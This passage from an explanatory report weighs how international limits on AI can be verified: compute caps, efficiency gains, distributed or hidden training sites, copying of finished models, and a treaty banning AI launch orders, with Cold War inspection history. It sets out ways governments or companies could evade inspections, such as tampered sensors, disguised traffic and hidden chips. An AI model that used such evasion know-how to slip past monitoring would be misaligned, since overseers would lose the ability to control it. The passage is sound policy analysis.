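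A company could try to defeat these checks by tampering with a sensor or disguising forbidden work as permitted work. Baker and colleagues expect the technical checks to remain beatable until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary visits as ready to use but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

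### Better methods and scattered sites

A ceiling on computation limits capability only as long as capable models need a lot of computation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt.)

If a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, then at the slowest of those rates it would take 1/27 as much computation in three years. The site with 1,000 chips could then train it in 11 days, and the container with 100 chips in three and a half months. After one year at the fastest rate, the container could train it in 48 days. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling until it applied to sites they could not find.

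They could try to slow this down by restricting research into better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the code and data behind training runs on monitored chips, but it concedes that this would not reach research at secret sites. Barnett suggests interviewing the fairly small number of researchers who can advance the field. These interviews would achieve much less if AI systems did the research.

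A developer could also spread one training run across many sites. Twenty sites with 500 chips each could in principle do the work of one site with 10,000, though usually less efficiently. Each site would look like an ordinary commercial building. Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored computers and having internet providers watch for suspicious data transfers, but a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

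Once a dangerous model exists, it is much harder to control. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. The largest published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government that deleted one could not prove it had kept no copy. Operators can also run a model across many computers in different countries. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that this would weaken several checks that work in a single large data center.

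Limits on deployed agents have the same software problem as limits on weapons. Inspectors might confirm that a data center is running a permitted model, but the chips do the same work whether a person reads the model's answers or a short program carries them out. If that program runs on a computer elsewhere, the inspectors will not see it. They could check a bank's rule that a person must confirm large transfers, because the bank enforces it at a fixed place, but they could not check that every agent in a country waits for approval.

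### One agreement with two rules

Suppose two nuclear states agree that no AI may order a nuclear launch and that no training run may exceed 10²⁵ operations. The table lists what an inspector could observe.

| Source of evidence | No AI may order a launch | No training run above 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Silos and test launches, but not who or what gives the order | Data centers above about 10 megawatts |
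| Sales and factories | Almost nothing, since an ordinary computer might be enough | Purchases of AI chips and the output of chip factories |
| Visits to declared sites | Crews, keys and local wiring | Number of chips, power use, data traffic and code |
| Records | Sealed records of exercises, if a government agreed to open them | Declared training runs that inspectors can partly repeat |
| People | A few officers and programmers with high security clearances | Hundreds of engineers, builders and suppliers |
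| What could stay hidden | A second route around the crew, or software installed after the visit | Small, scattered or well-hidden sites |

A government could break the launch rule by connecting its warning computers to the system that sends launch messages. This might take a few dozen people and no new buildings. The connection could then sit unused for years, and the other state would have almost nothing to find in that time. Unless someone disclosed the violation, the other state would probably learn of it only from a launch.

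To break the training rule within a month, a government would need about 10,000 hidden chips. It would have to buy them outside the registry, supply 10 megawatts of power, get rid of the heat and keep everyone involved quiet. The other state would have a fair chance of noticing, but it would have to act before the month was over, because afterward the model could be copied. Daley similarly says that detection that comes too late provides information but no warning.

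A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ operations within a month would take about a million chips, roughly as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for worldwide. But a higher limit would allow more dangerous models.

The launch rule as written would not forbid Viktor Surikov's trigger for Soviet missiles, because the trigger was not AI. A rule against any launch without a human decision would cover it.

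The two states would still have to agree on how much checking was enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley writes that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects similar arguments over AI. Each state would limit access for fear of spying, the remaining doubt would lead its rival to demand more access, and opponents at home would cite any possible form of cheating as a reason to reject the whole agreement.

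### Does a rule that suits both sides need checking?

Countries follow some rules without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and on blinding lasers, which states regularly respect although neither ban has a system for checking compliance. Lin applies the same reasoning to nuclear command. He thinks governments should not rely on agreements to limit a rival's AI, but can reduce the danger from their own by restraining themselves.

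The launch rule fits this reasoning fairly well. If one state secretly automated its launch decision, the other would be in more danger from a mistaken launch, but it would gain little by automating its own. A second machine would not prevent the first one's mistakes and could make its own. Each state therefore has a reason to keep a person in charge whatever the other does, if enough of its forces would survive an attack.

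Training limits are different, because a state that obeys them could fall behind one that cheats. Barnett argues that, for this reason, almost any lasting restraint on AI development would need international verification. Unchecked promises are also a poor fit for autonomous weapons, since a drone that fires without waiting for an operator may destroy one that waits. Altmann warns that even honest governments may secretly keep forbidden weapons if they fear others are doing so.

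The launch rule could still fail if a government began to doubt that its leaders or missiles would survive a first strike. Inspections would probably not help much, for the reasons above. Better-protected forces and communications would do more, because they would remove the motive for cheating.

Self-interest is also a weaker safeguard for the steps before the decision. A leader who wants to keep the final choice may still welcome software that gives faster warnings and clearer advice. Lin warns that software could do everything up to the final recommendation without breaking a promise of human control. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to see such an arrangement, so a country's own fail-safe review may be the only chance to find it.
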